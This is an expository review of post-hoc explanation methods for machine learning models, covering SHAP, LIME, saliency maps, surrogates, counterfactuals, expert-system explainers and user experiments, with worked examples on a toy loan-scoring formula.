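# Fidelity and Reusability of Post-hoc Explanations of Machine Learning Models

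## What post-hoc explanations are, and what fidelity and reuse mean

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine learning model's output, produced by a separate procedure after the model has been trained. The model is a function that takes in features, such as an applicant's income, the words of a review or the pixels of a photograph, and returns a score or a label. Training sets the model's internal numbers by fitting it to past examples. A large neural network can have millions of these numbers, and a person who reads them learns almost nothing about why one applicant scored higher than another. People in the field call such a model a black box. *Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020) describes explanations as usually taking the form of a coloured heatmap over an image, highlighted words in a text, or a set of rules for tabular data.

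The other way to get an explanation is to use a model that a person can read, such as a short decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no questions). Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, call such explanations intrinsic. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give the usual reason for preferring post-hoc methods: they apply to any model, so nobody has to give up accuracy for readability. But a post-hoc explanation is separate from the model and can be wrong about it. Much of the research in this field concerns how often that happens, how to tell, and whether an answer for one model is useful for another.

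### Bespoke and generated explanations

To make the definitions easy to check, suppose a lender scores applicants by the formula s = 2I + H + 3IH, where I is 1 for an applicant with a steady income, H is 1 for an applicant with a good credit history, and each is 0 otherwise. An applicant with neither scores 0, one with only a good history scores 1, one with only a steady income scores 2, and one with both scores 6. The 3IH term adds three points only when an applicant has both, so there is no obviously right way to split those points between income and history. The applicant who wants an explanation has both, so s = 6.

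A bespoke explanation is one that people write for a particular system. An employee who knows the formula might write, "Your income and your credit history each helped, and having both helped a good deal more," and set the website to show that sentence to everyone who scores 6. The sentence is true and easy to read, but it is specific to this formula. If the lender refits the model next year, the website will keep showing the old sentence until somebody rewrites it, which is a problem because the law may require the lender to give reasons. A generated explanation is one that a procedure computes from the model itself, using its inputs and outputs or its internal values. A program could run the formula again with income set to 0, find that the score falls to 1, and print "income: 5". The same program would also work on next year's model.

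Some explanations are hard to classify. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) repeats an example from older rule-based expert systems, in which the program's explanation for a tax cut lists the preconditions, high inflation and trade deficits, and states that both currently hold. People write the rules in such a system, and the program identifies the one that applied. Other systems insert computed numbers into a prewritten sentence. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, does not count such a template as a new explanation, since it only rewords the numbers, and proposes evaluating the numbers themselves.

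Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one output, and a global explanation concerns the whole model. Dasgupta and colleagues illustrate the difference with decision trees. A reader can understand the whole of a small tree, and therefore every prediction it makes. With a big tree, the reader can still follow the single path that led to one prediction. In the loan example, "losing the income subtracts five points" is correct as a local statement about this applicant but false as a global statement, because an applicant without a credit history would lose only two points.

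### What each method computes

Researchers have studied feature attribution more than any other kind of explanation. An attribution gives each feature a number for its share in the output, and the crudest way to get one is to remove each feature in turn. Removing income lowers the score from 6 to 1, a loss of 5, and removing history lowers it from 6 to 2, a loss of 4. The losses total 9, three more than the original score, because removing either feature also removes the joint bonus, so the method counts the bonus twice.

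Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which gets rid of the double counting by averaging. It borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a team's winnings among the players. Start from a baseline with no features present, add the features one at a time, and record how much the output changes when feature i joins. Do this for every possible order and take the average. As a formula:

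$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here N is the set of all n features, S runs over every group of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i.

The baseline is all zeros, so an absent feature counts as 0. Adding income first raises the score from 0 to 2, and adding it after history raises the score from 1 to 6. Income's SHAP value is the average of these two increases, 2 and 5, which is 3.5. History gets the average of 1 and 4, which is 2.5, and the two values add up to 6. SHAP thus splits the joint bonus equally between the two features.

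Lundberg and Lee call this adding-up property local accuracy. They prove that only one set of additive attributions has it together with two further properties: an absent feature gets zero, and a feature whose contribution grows when the model changes never gets a smaller number. This result applies only once someone has defined "absent". Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider this often the most consequential choice in the calculation. If we keep the same model but replace the all-zeros baseline with the average over the four equally common kinds of applicant, income gets 2.125 and history gets 1.625. These add up to 3.75, the gap between this applicant's score of 6 and the mean score of 2.25.

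Correlated features make the problem worse because the attributions then depend on which values replace an absent feature. In Lundberg and Lee's definition, an absent feature takes the values typical of applicants who share the features that are present. In a variant that Günther and colleagues describe as widely used, it takes values from all applicants. Suppose half of all applicants have both advantages and half have neither. Lundberg and Lee's definition then gives income and history 1.5 each, because each can be inferred from the other, while the variant gives 1.75 and 1.25.

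*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a model's prediction using only the model's outputs. LIME describes the input by the presence or absence of pieces that a person can recognise, such as words in a text or patches of an image. It makes many copies of the input with some pieces switched off at random, runs the model on each copy, and gives less weight to copies further from the original. It then fits a linear model to the weighted results, limiting the number of features so that a person can read it. The coefficients of this linear model are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L is the weighted squared error between g and the complex model f, π is the weighting, and Ω is a penalty for the complexity of g.

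The loan has only four possible copies, so there is no need to sample. If a copy with one feature switched off counts a quarter as much as the original, and a copy with both switched off counts a sixteenth, the coefficients are 4.4 for income and 3.4 for history. With a narrower weighting they approach 5 and 4, the removal figures, and with a flat weighting they fall to 3.5 and 2.5. The coefficients therefore depend heavily on the width of the neighbourhood, which the user sets. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's weights are a rule of thumb, and they derive the weighting that makes the same kind of regression return SHAP values.

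An older and faster method for images uses the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the score that an image classifier gives to one class and computed its derivative with respect to each pixel, which measures how quickly the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. The size of the derivative (the largest across the colour channels) becomes the pixel's brightness in a "saliency map". Computing the map takes only one backward pass through the network. If the loan formula could accept values between 0 and 1, its gradient for this applicant would be 5 for income and 4 for history, and for an applicant with neither it would be 2 and 1. The gradient matches the removal figures because this formula is a straight line in each feature taken alone, which is seldom true of deep networks.

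A surrogate is a simple model that someone trains to imitate a complex one and then interprets in its place. LIME builds a small one around each input. Global surrogates go back at least to *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995), whose TREPAN algorithm queried a trained neural network and grew a decision tree from the results. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) extracted a tree from a random forest (a large collection of trees) that predicted diabetes risk. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) points out that such a surrogate is judged by how well it matches the black box, not the original data, so it can score perfectly while copying the model's mistakes.

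The best linear fit to the scores of the four possible loan applicants, weighted equally, is −0.75 + 3.5I + 2.5H. It explains 89% of the variance, but it predicts 5.25 for the applicant who scored 6, and −0.75 for an applicant with neither advantage, a score that the real formula can never produce.

Counterfactual explanations give a changed input that would have received a different output, rather than a set of weights. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a lender refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 who would have received it with an income of £45,000. Ideally the change is the smallest one that alters the outcome, though they add that several different counterfactuals may help a person more than the closest one alone. Günther and colleagues note that the search algorithms used in practice do not always find the closest one. There can also be more than one closest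 counterfactual. Suppose a lender approves scores of 4 or more, and an applicant who gets the loan would have been refused without their income or without their history. Those two counterfactuals are equally close.

A rationale is a subset of the input, typically a few words, that serves as the basis of the output. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained one component to select short, coherent fragments of a text and another to predict from those fragments alone. Because the two components train together, their system is a new model with rationales built in, whereas a post-hoc procedure looks for the same kind of subset in a finished model. According to *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025), a good rationale is short, runs in consecutive stretches, and is enough to classify the text, while the leftover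 words are not. With the approval line at 4, the only sufficient rationale for the loan is income and history together, but income alone would be enough if the line were 2.

### What "accurate" can mean

The SHAP values of 3.5 and 2.5 are accurate in the sense that they sum exactly to the score. As a forecast of what the applicant would lose without the income, however, 3.5 is too low by 1.5 points, since the true loss is 5. The linear surrogate has the same coefficients and captures 89% of the variance across applicants, but it is off by 0.75 for the applicant who wanted the explanation. A vendor who calls an explanation accurate could mean any of these kinds of accuracy, which differ even in a model with two inputs and no noise.

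Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. For surrogates, *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) distinguishes external fidelity, agreement between the two models' predictions, from internal fidelity, agreement between the ways they arrive at them. A lookup table with the entries 0, 1, 2 and 6 has perfect external fidelity to the loan formula, though it does no arithmetic. Fidelity has competing formal measures, and Dembinsky and colleagues found no consensus among them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that perfect fidelity is a "unicorn", because an explanation is an approximation and has to leave something out. They prefer to treat fidelity as a matter of degree, which may vary across models, tasks and inputs. That seems right,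 and it makes calling a method "faithful" nearly meaningless without saying how faithful it is and for which models, tasks and inputs.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a reader, whether or not it is true of the model. People easily confuse it with fidelity, and Jacovi and Goldberg think the confusion is dangerous. Their worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but false explanation of how the model reached it. People can't check an explanation's fidelity just by looking at it, because they would have to understand the model already, in which case they wouldn't need the explanation.

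A measurable benefit to users is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct outputs, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model computed those outputs.

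Fidelity is also separate from the model's accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and labelled 94% of held-out posts correctly. The explanation of one post gave weight to words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re". In the training data, "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. These words have nothing to do with atheism, but the fault lay in the classifier, and an explanation that cited more sensible words would have been less faithful to it. Similarly, the SHAP values for the lender's formula would still be 3.5 and 2.5 if the formula predicted repayment no better than a coin toss.

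Stability is whether an explanation stays the same when someone reruns the explainer or retrains the model. LIME draws its altered copies of the input at random, so two runs can give different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this sampling noise, while *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that LIME involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Instability is a bad sign, but stability alone is easy to achieve. A program that prints "income 3.5, history 2.5" for every applicant is perfectly stable, but its output is wrong for an applicant with neither advantage.

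Suppose the lender retrains the model and gets s = 3I + 3H. With the approval line at 4, the new model approves the same people, and this applicant still scores 6, but the SHAP values are now 3 and 3. The explanation changed because the model did, as a faithful explanation should. Because two models can reach the same prediction in different ways, Dembinsky and colleagues do not require explanations to agree across different models.

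### Three kinds of reuse

Writing an explanation for every new model is slow, and generated explanations are attractive largely because people hope to reuse them. People might reuse any of three things.

Reuse of the method means applying the same explanation procedure to a new system without rewriting it. Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME so that it could explain classifiers that did not exist yet. On a laptop, it explained a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds and one from a large image network in about ten minutes. A method that runs on a new model may still explain it badly. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". LIME describes a photograph by which patches are present, so it would run without error and return a list of patches, but no such list can express that the whole picture is brown.

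Reuse of the test result means relying on a fidelity result from one setting when working in another. The loan surrogate explained 89% of the variance when the four kinds of applicant were equally common. With the same formula, the same surrogate explains only 16% at a branch where nobody has both advantages and the other three kinds are equally common. Dasgupta and colleagues make the general point that the fidelity of an explanation system, on their measures, depends on the data it is applied to, so users may have to measure it again in each new setting. They suggest that an explanation of an animal recogniser that ignores marsupials might be reasonable in North America but not in Australia.

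Reusing an explanation's content means taking what people learn from it about one model as true of another model, another population or the world. "Income counts for more than history" is true of this applicant's score under the lender's original formula but false under 3I + 3H, which approves the same applicants. SHAP values also can't show whether a steady income makes people repay their loans. Most attribution methods compute associations, as Sarpong and Commey stress, and these can be read as causal effects only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a person who trusts somebody more for being a Capricorn. The star sign explains the trust but is not evidence of trustworthiness. Scientists still want to reuse content because, according to *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues,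 2022), they care about models only as a gateway to understanding phenomena.

Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at another. SHAP runs on both loan formulas without alteration, and its values add up to the score in both, as the theorem guarantees, but this doesn't show whether a surrogate that fitted one branch will fit the next. If fidelity remains high at the next lender, the explanations there are true of that lender's model, which may weigh income and history quite differently. An explanation's content can also still apply where the method doesn't work. If a steady income helps people repay everywhere, that remains true at a lender whose model is a decision tree, even though a gradient method returns zero for every feature there because the tree's output changes in steps.

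## Builders' reports: explanations written by hand and explanations generated by the system

The choice between handwritten and generated explanations first arose in expert systems, programs that apply human specialists' rules to problems such as medical diagnosis. *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* (Lacave and Diez, 2004) identifies a 1972 program for disorders of the body's salts and acidity as one of the first expert systems with any explanations. It displayed answers that its programmer had typed into the source code. MYCIN, a program from the same decade that advised doctors on infections, translated its rules into English whenever a doctor typed "why" or "how".

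Much of the evidence on how these approaches work in practice comes from the people who built the systems. Their reports are good evidence that a design can work, and sometimes of what resources it requires. They are also fairly believable about failures, especially when builders describe the faults of their own earlier programs. But they are weak evidence that one kind of explanation is better than another, because the builders judged their own work, usually without using a control group or testing a rival system on the same cases.

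### The Digitalis Advisor and XPLAIN

The most detailed early report is Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981). It describes the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program developed at MIT that asked a doctor for facts about the patient and recommended a dose of digitalis. The drug strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but slightly too much is poisonous, and some patients tolerate less than others. In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud, which Swartout answered in person. One user asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout answered that the patient was due for surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis. Swartout taped the sessions but did not formally analyze them, so they show that users ask for reasons but not how often.

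The easiest way to supply such a reason is to write it down in advance. Swartout calls this canned text and objects to it for several reasons. A programmer can change the code and forget to change the text, as happened on the lender's website in the loan example. The programmer also has to foresee every question, which is nearly impossible for a large program. Because the computer treats the stored sentences as meaningless strings, it can't use them to draw an analogy or to give the same explanation in less detail.

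The Digitalis Advisor avoided the first problem by translating its code into English. When a user asked how it checked for sensitivity due to calcium, it printed roughly this explanation. If the patient's serum calcium is above 10, or the patient is receiving calcium intravenously, the program sets the "factor of reduction due to hypercalcemia" to 0.75 and adds hypercalcemia to the list of reasons for reduction. Otherwise, it sets the factor to 1.00 and removes hypercalcemia from the list. This explanation matches the code and will still match it after any edit, because the program generates the explanation from the current code.

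The translated rule is still a poor answer to a doctor who wants to know why calcium matters. High calcium and digitalis each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, so together they can set off a dangerous rhythm. The programmers used this fact when they wrote the rule, but the program can run the rule without it. Swartout compares this to baking a cake without knowing why the recipe calls for baking powder. The translation also included steps that only a computer needs. In an explanation of how the program dealt with a patient's underactive thyroid, three of the four substeps were updates to internal lists, which Swartout thought more likely to confuse a physician than to help. An explanation could therefore have high fidelity and still be barely usable by its readers.

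MYCIN had the same problem. Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, describe its translated rules as accurate but incomplete. For one serious infection, MYCIN recommended carbenicillin together with a second antibiotic, but the rule it displayed omitted the fact that the two drugs work better in combination. Their own prototype generated explanations from a chain of causes, and could also display a short handwritten justification where the builders had decided not to break a step down further. The builders also gave each concept a complexity score, which the program used to leave out steps. In their example, eight concepts link an overactive parathyroid gland to kidney stones, but a near-beginner who asks about the link sees only three.

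Swartout's solution was XPLAIN, a system that wrote the advisor's code and recorded how it did so. People supplied it with two kinds of knowledge. The Domain Model contained facts, such as that high calcium and digitalis can each disturb the heart's pacemaking. The Domain Principles contained general know-how. One principle, slightly simplified, is that the patient should get less of the drug if a finding in the patient can cause a dangerous condition that the drug can also cause.

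An automatic programmer called the Writer started from the goal "administer digitalis" and split it into increasingly specific goals. When it reached the goal of anticipating toxicity, it searched the Domain Model for findings that fitted the principle for that goal. High calcium and low potassium both did, so it wrote a dose-reduction step for each. The resulting tree of goals, called the Refinement Structure, linked every step of the finished program to the principle and facts that had produced it. When a doctor asked why the program asked for the calcium level, the English Generator looked up the current step in the tree and printed the principle with the facts filled in. If the doctor had already asked about potassium, it gave a shorter answer that mentioned the similarity. Stored text could do this only if someone had anticipated that order of questions.

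Swartout's English routines were much like the old ones, and he credits the improvement to the record of the program's design. He also set out which parts would have to change for a new medical field:

| Part of XPLAIN | What it does | For a new medical field |
|---|---|---|
| Domain Model | Holds the facts about causes and effects | People replace it |
| Domain Principles | Hold the general methods of treatment | People replace them |
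| Writer | Turns goals into a working program | Stays the same |
| Refinement Structure | Records how the Writer reached each step | The Writer builds a new one |
| English Generator | Turns the record into sentences | Stays the same |

The paper describes only the digitalis program, so the last column is a forecast. If the forecast is right, the procedure for explaining is reusable, but people still have to write down the medical knowledge for each field, as facts and principles rather than finished sentences. Because the code and its explanation come from the same facts, they cannot easily become inconsistent. However, a mistaken arrow in the Domain Model would produce both a bad dosing rule and a fluent justification for it, and that justification would be faithful to the program.

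XPLAIN also worked only because people had reasons for each step and could write them down. A trained neural network has no such record, because nobody chose its individual parameter values.

### One explainer for several fields

Swartout and others later developed the Explainable Expert System framework (EES), a kit for building expert systems that included an explanation component. In *Explainable (and Maintainable) Expert Systems*, Neches, Swartout and Moore present the approach as a way to capture the unstated knowledge behind a system's design, which would make the system easier to maintain as well as to explain. In *Explanations in knowledge systems*, Swartout, Paris and Moore write that the framework was meant to explain a system's actions, general strategies and vocabulary.

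Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, set out nine requirements for the explanation component. One is fidelity, which they took to mean that the program must generate its text from the same knowledge it uses to solve problems. This ruled out both stored text and templates, since nobody can ensure that either will stay accurate as the system changes. Another is portability, because the explainer was part of a general kit. It could include only strategies that did not depend on the field, and users would add any special ones they needed.

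They met both requirements by separating the way people explain things from the facts being explained. The explainer had a library of strategies drawn from studies of human explanations. One system built with EES advised programmers on their Lisp code, and Moore and Paris show how it recommended replacing one command with another. To persuade the user, the explainer chose to contrast the two commands in terms of a shared goal, making the code easier to maintain. It then looked up a relevant difference: the old command works only on simple variables and the new one on "generalized" variables. Its record of the user showed that this term was unfamiliar, so it added a definition. The strategy isn't specific to Lisp and could also be used to recommend one drug over another.

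Moore and Paris report that developers had used EES to build the Lisp advisor, systems for diagnosing faults in a space station and in local computer networks, and a system for advising physicians in a cardiac intensive care unit. The developers could reuse "a considerable number" of the strategies across these fields, including those for justifying an action, defining a term and describing an object. This is better evidence of reuse than Swartout's forecast, but Moore and Paris don't say how many strategies carried over or how many the developers had to write for each field, and they expected some fields to need more. The explainer could move between fields because all four systems were built with EES and stored their knowledge in the form it required. It would not have helped with an existing program written another way.

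Moore and Paris argued that this design gave faithful explanations, but they did not measure fidelity. Their argument is strong but incomplete. A program that takes its facts from the knowledge it reasons with is unlikely to cite facts it doesn't have, but the explainer also selects which facts to mention, and a selection of true facts can give a false impression of which ones mattered.

Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues observe in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* (1998) that expert system developers had not been eager to adopt frameworks like EES. Developers had to write down abstract knowledge that the system did not need to solve problems, which seemed like a lot of work for the sake of the explanations. They mention a popular textbook on expert systems that stresses the importance of explanation twice in its introduction but does not discuss it in the 600 pages that follow.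 Barzilay and colleagues had a reason to be critical because they were promoting a competing design, but a review by Lacave and Diez six years later supports them. It found that explanation methods were seldom used in real applications and that most expert systems of the day gave even poorer explanations than MYCIN had.

### Explanations rebuilt by a separate process

Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, gave up the requirement that had shaped EES. They argued that a record of a program's steps suits the engineers who maintain it far better than the people who use it, and that a good explanation often has to reorganise the reasoning substantially and add information. In their view, explaining is a second problem for the computer to solve, and it requires a separate body of knowledge about the field. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem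 Solving*, extended the criticism to XPLAIN, whose explanations he called excellent but best suited to engineers.

In their prototype, REX, the expert system solved the problem and produced a set of clues about its reasoning. A filter selected which clues to pass on, and a separate module searched its own knowledge for a route from those clues to the conclusion. A last module put the route into English. Kühn and Birk's *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans* describes a later tool that does not rely on the record of the program's reasoning at all. It reconstructs lines of reasoning that might justify the result.

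This approach gives up internal fidelity, since the explanation need not reach the answer the way the program did. Wick acknowledges that the explainer rebuilds "plausible connections" between the parts of the reasoning it can observe, may include material that played no part in the original reasoning, and may present an easier method if the program's is too complicated for the user. To account for the loan applicant's score of 6, such an explainer might print that people with a steady income and a good credit history usually repay their debts. That explanation is sensible, probably true, and uses the right inputs. But the explainer could print the same sentence if the lender switched from 2I + H + 3IH to 3I + 3H, because the sentence depends on general knowledge about borrowers and not on the formula.

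Wick defends this approach by arguing that human experts do the same. They remember only part of how they solved a problem and fill the gaps from textbooks and other knowledge, which may be one reason their explanations are so good. This seems fine for a user who mainly wants grounds for believing a correct answer. It is riskier when the answer is wrong, because the explainer will look for the best available case for a mistake, and the result may be more persuasive than a faithful account. Wick suggests that the search could instead expose the mistake, since trying to justify a rule the system had learned from experience might reveal exceptions to it. That would be an advantage, but he reports no case of it.

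Barzilay and colleagues objected instead that REX had to repeat much of the reasoning that the expert system had already done. They tried a compromise in the Security Assistant, a program that recommends defences for computer systems. A specialist first wrote a few example explanations by hand. An engineer then identified the concepts they used and designed a simplified model of the field around those concepts. The expert system filled in this model while it reasoned, and the program generated the explanations that users saw.

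The simplified model made the text more readable but left out some detail. Inside the expert system, the relation "prevents" connected five things: a defence, its location, the damage it prevents, the places where it prevents that damage, and any damage that would cancel the defence. In the simplified model, it connected only the defence and the damage. The design also made it hard to explain to users why the program was asking a question, because the simplified model did not follow the order of the reasoning. Barzilay and colleagues suggest that the knowledge of how to explain car repair might be reused for helicopter repair, because the two expert systems would be similar in type, but they did not try it.

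### Training a model on people's explanations

An explainer can translate an expert system's rules, but a model that learns from data may have no such rules to translate. For these models, Hind, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *TED* (Teaching Explanations for Decisions), proposed having people supply the reasons and training the model to return them. TED adds an explanation to the usual training pair of an input and the correct decision, so a loan application might come with the decision "reject" and the reason "insufficient salary". In the simplest version, a program merges the decision and the reason into one label, "reject: insufficient salary", trains any standard classifier to predict the merged labels, and splits each prediction back into its two parts.

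A TED system automatically selects a reason for each new case, but only from the list that people wrote. Hind and colleagues state that it "does not create any new explanations" and count this as an advantage. An auditor can read every reason the system might give for refusing a loan, and the reasons will be in language that suits their readers. But if none of these reasons fits an applicant's situation, the system will still return one of them.

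They tested the idea on two datasets. The first contained 4,520 positions in noughts and crosses, each labelled with a preferred move and one of four reasons, such as winning or blocking the opponent. On positions held out of training, the model gave the correct explanation 96.3% of the time. The second contained about 10,000 applications for home equity loans, where the figure was 99.4%. Decisions were also more accurate when the model was asked for explanations, rising from 96.5% to 97.4% on the moves and from 99.2% to 99.6% on the loans.

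These results are less impressive than they look because no expert wrote the explanations in either test. A short list of rules generated the reasons for the moves. The loan data came without reasons, so the researchers took two rules that predicted repayment with 72% accuracy, changed the repayment label wherever it disagreed with them, and derived eight possible explanations from the rules. If the 72% held across the whole dataset, they changed more than a quarter of the labels. Hind and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracies may be artificially high. They still conclude that a model can learn explanations very accurately when the explanations follow simple logic, and that learning them improves its decisions.

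*Teaching Meaningful Explanations* (Codella, Hind and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper by an overlapping team, used annotations made by people and reported much worse results. For one dataset, a non-expert had sorted photographs of skin lesions into 47 groups by appearance, and each lesion's group served as its explanation. The best method picked the correct group for about 45% of the test images, which is far better than chance, but a clinic could hardly rely on it. Group membership also explains little, since it means only that the lesion looks like others in the group.

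Even a 99.4% match between the model's stated reasons and those in the dataset would not measure fidelity, because a model can learn to output "insufficient salary" from some other feature that tends to accompany low salaries. Hind and colleagues write that their method, TED, seeks to replicate a human expert's reasoning and makes no attempt to probe the model's. Like reconstructive explanation, TED thus aims for reasons that an expert would accept. It can be reused with any supervised classifier, but each new field needs its own set of reasons, since a lender can't do much with those written for skin lesions. Supplying them may take little extra time, as Codella and colleagues cite research in which experts often took no longer to give a label with a reason than to give the label alone.

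### What carried over between a bank and a school

In *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design*, Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2022) counted what they reused, which is unusual. Their method is for organisations legally required to explain automated decisions. A legal or business expert writes the sentences that people should receive, and the application logs the data, steps and organisations involved in each decision. An engineer then writes queries that pull the relevant details from the log, and "explanation plans" that fit those details into the sentences. The team tried the method on simulations of a credit card application and the allocation of school places. Both simulations used fictitious data and were built with advice from a credit reference agency and a local education authority.

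The credit card scenario had 22 explanation plans served by 11 queries. The school scenario had 11 plans served by 5 queries, according to the text, although the paper's table lists 4. Huynh and colleagues take these figures as a sign of high potential for reuse, but the figures measure sharing within an application. Two sentences about the same credit records can use the same query, which saves work, but the school still needed its own queries, explanation plans and templates for the log. The software that runs the queries and assembles the sentences was reused without further development. The team also adapted its two reader profiles, one for the person affected and one for staff, mostly by changing "borrower" to "guardian" and "the bank" to "the school". The division is much the same as in XPLAIN, with a reusable engine and new content for every field.

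The paper also reports how long the explanations took to build, which few of the older reports do. The credit card explanations took an estimated 6.5 hours per sentence, including some time spent building the shared software. The school explanations came afterwards and took about 2 hours per sentence, or 3.2 working days for 12 sentences. Huynh and colleagues regard 2 hours as an upper bound because the engineers had no graphical tools, but it could easily be too low for anyone else, since the three engineers co-wrote the paper and knew the method well. The estimate is based on the dates of their first and last edits and the share of their time they gave to the project. It leaves out the work of deciding what the explanations should contain, connecting the software to a real decision system, and checking the results with users. The team did interview 12 people, who were very positive about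 the explanations, but all of them worked in credit referencing or school admissions and none was a rejected applicant.

The method's fidelity is uneven. The details in each sentence come from the log, so they should be correct for that decision as long as someone updates the setup whenever the decision process changes. The wording around them is fixed and can imply more than the log supports. For example, one plan produces sentences that begin "Your credit score was impacted by" and then list every credit record from which the decision was derived, including any that the scoring model received but gave no weight. Huynh and colleagues say that their method does not explain the inner workings of the model. They suggest adding LIME or SHAP results to the log so that a query could pick out the influential data, though the sentence would then be only as faithful as those results.

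## Experiments comparing human-made, machine-made and uninformative explanations

The people who developed explanation methods mostly judged their own explanations. In an experiment, researchers instead show several groups of participants the same outputs with different explanations, or with none, and compare the groups. The researchers can measure how helpful participants find an explanation, how much participants trust the system, and how often they make the right decision. They can't measure fidelity this way, because participants can't judge it from the explanation alone.

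It is easy to ask people how much they trust a system, but more trust is better only if the system deserves it. In *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from appropriate reliance, which means following a system when it is right and ignoring it when it is wrong. They describe the evidence that explanations increase trust as mixed and inconclusive.

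### Human and machine highlights

In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) compared human-made and machine-made explanations. They first paid 40 people to answer questions about short passages and explain why their answers were correct, either by highlighting words or by writing a sentence or two. This produced 156 explanations, 74 highlighted and 82 written. Of the written ones, 60 copied or paraphrased the passage, 16 were irrelevant, incomplete or in support of a wrong answer, and only six clarified something or ruled out a tempting wrong answer. One of those six concerned the top annual fee for day pupils at British public schools. The passage gave £21,000 for day pupils and £27,000 for boarders, and the participant pointed out that the higher figure was for boarders.

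The machine explanations concerned BERT, a language model that is small by current standards and answers a question by marking where the answer starts and ends in the passage. Two attribution methods scored how much each word contributed to BERT's answer. Integrated gradients adds up the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one. Conservative LRP, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the output score back through the network's layers to the words. ChatGPT also wrote explanations, but it was given only the passage, the question and the answer, so its explanations could not describe what BERT had done.

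The human and machine highlights overlapped by about 21%. This figure is roughly the average machine score on the words that people highlighted, and it ranged from 16% to 24% depending on the method and on whether the person and BERT were both right or both wrong. People highlighted about 15 words, while the machine highlights were scattered across the passage. People marked the evidence that an answer was correct, whereas an attribution is supposed to mark the words that influenced BERT. Because BERT may rely on different words than people do, a low overlap doesn't show that the machine highlights were unfaithful.

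Pafla and colleagues then showed explanations to 136 new participants. Each participant judged whether eight answers were correct, half of which were wrong, and saw either one kind of explanation or none. The researchers told everyone that the answers and explanations came from an AI, although people had given the answers shown with human explanations. To make the machine highlights look more human, the researchers displayed only the 15 highest-scoring words.

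Participants rated the human highlights as more helpful than either kind of machine highlight. On a five-point scale, the human highlights scored 1.2 points higher than those from integrated gradients. However, control highlights that marked only the answer in the passage were about as helpful as the human highlights, so participants may just have wanted to know where to look.

The ratings did not match how well people judged the answers. People judged 81% of the answers correctly with integrated gradients, the explanation rated least helpful, 79% with no explanation, 73% with conservative LRP, and 72% with the human highlights. In a separate set of questions for written explanations, the figures were 77% with the human clarifications, 73% with no explanation, and 68% with ChatGPT's text. None of these differences was statistically significant. With about 15 people in each group, the experiment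 was too small to detect or rule out the modest effects usual in this field, as Pafla and colleagues acknowledge. It gives good evidence that people prefer human highlights to these machine ones, but almost none that either kind helps them spot mistakes.

### How a helpful explanation can lower accuracy

An explanation of a wrong answer usually supports that answer. One question in the experiment was which title Genghis Khan received posthumously. The correct answer, given in the passage, was Khagan, but BERT answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty". Conservative LRP highlighted the words "posthumously declared", which come just before BERT's answer in the passage and resemble the wording of the question. A reader who checks the highlighted words will find apparent support for the wrong answer and may not look back at the earlier part of the sentence, which contains the right one.

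Across all the groups, participants accepted 95% of the right answers but also 48% of the wrong ones, so more persuasive explanations could do more harm than good. If a more persuasive explanation halved how often participants rejected both right and wrong answers, their accuracy would rise by less than 3 percentage points on the right answers and fall by 26 on the wrong ones. With half the answers wrong, as in this experiment, their overall accuracy would fall by about 12 points. The gains and losses would balance only if the model were right about 91% of the time.

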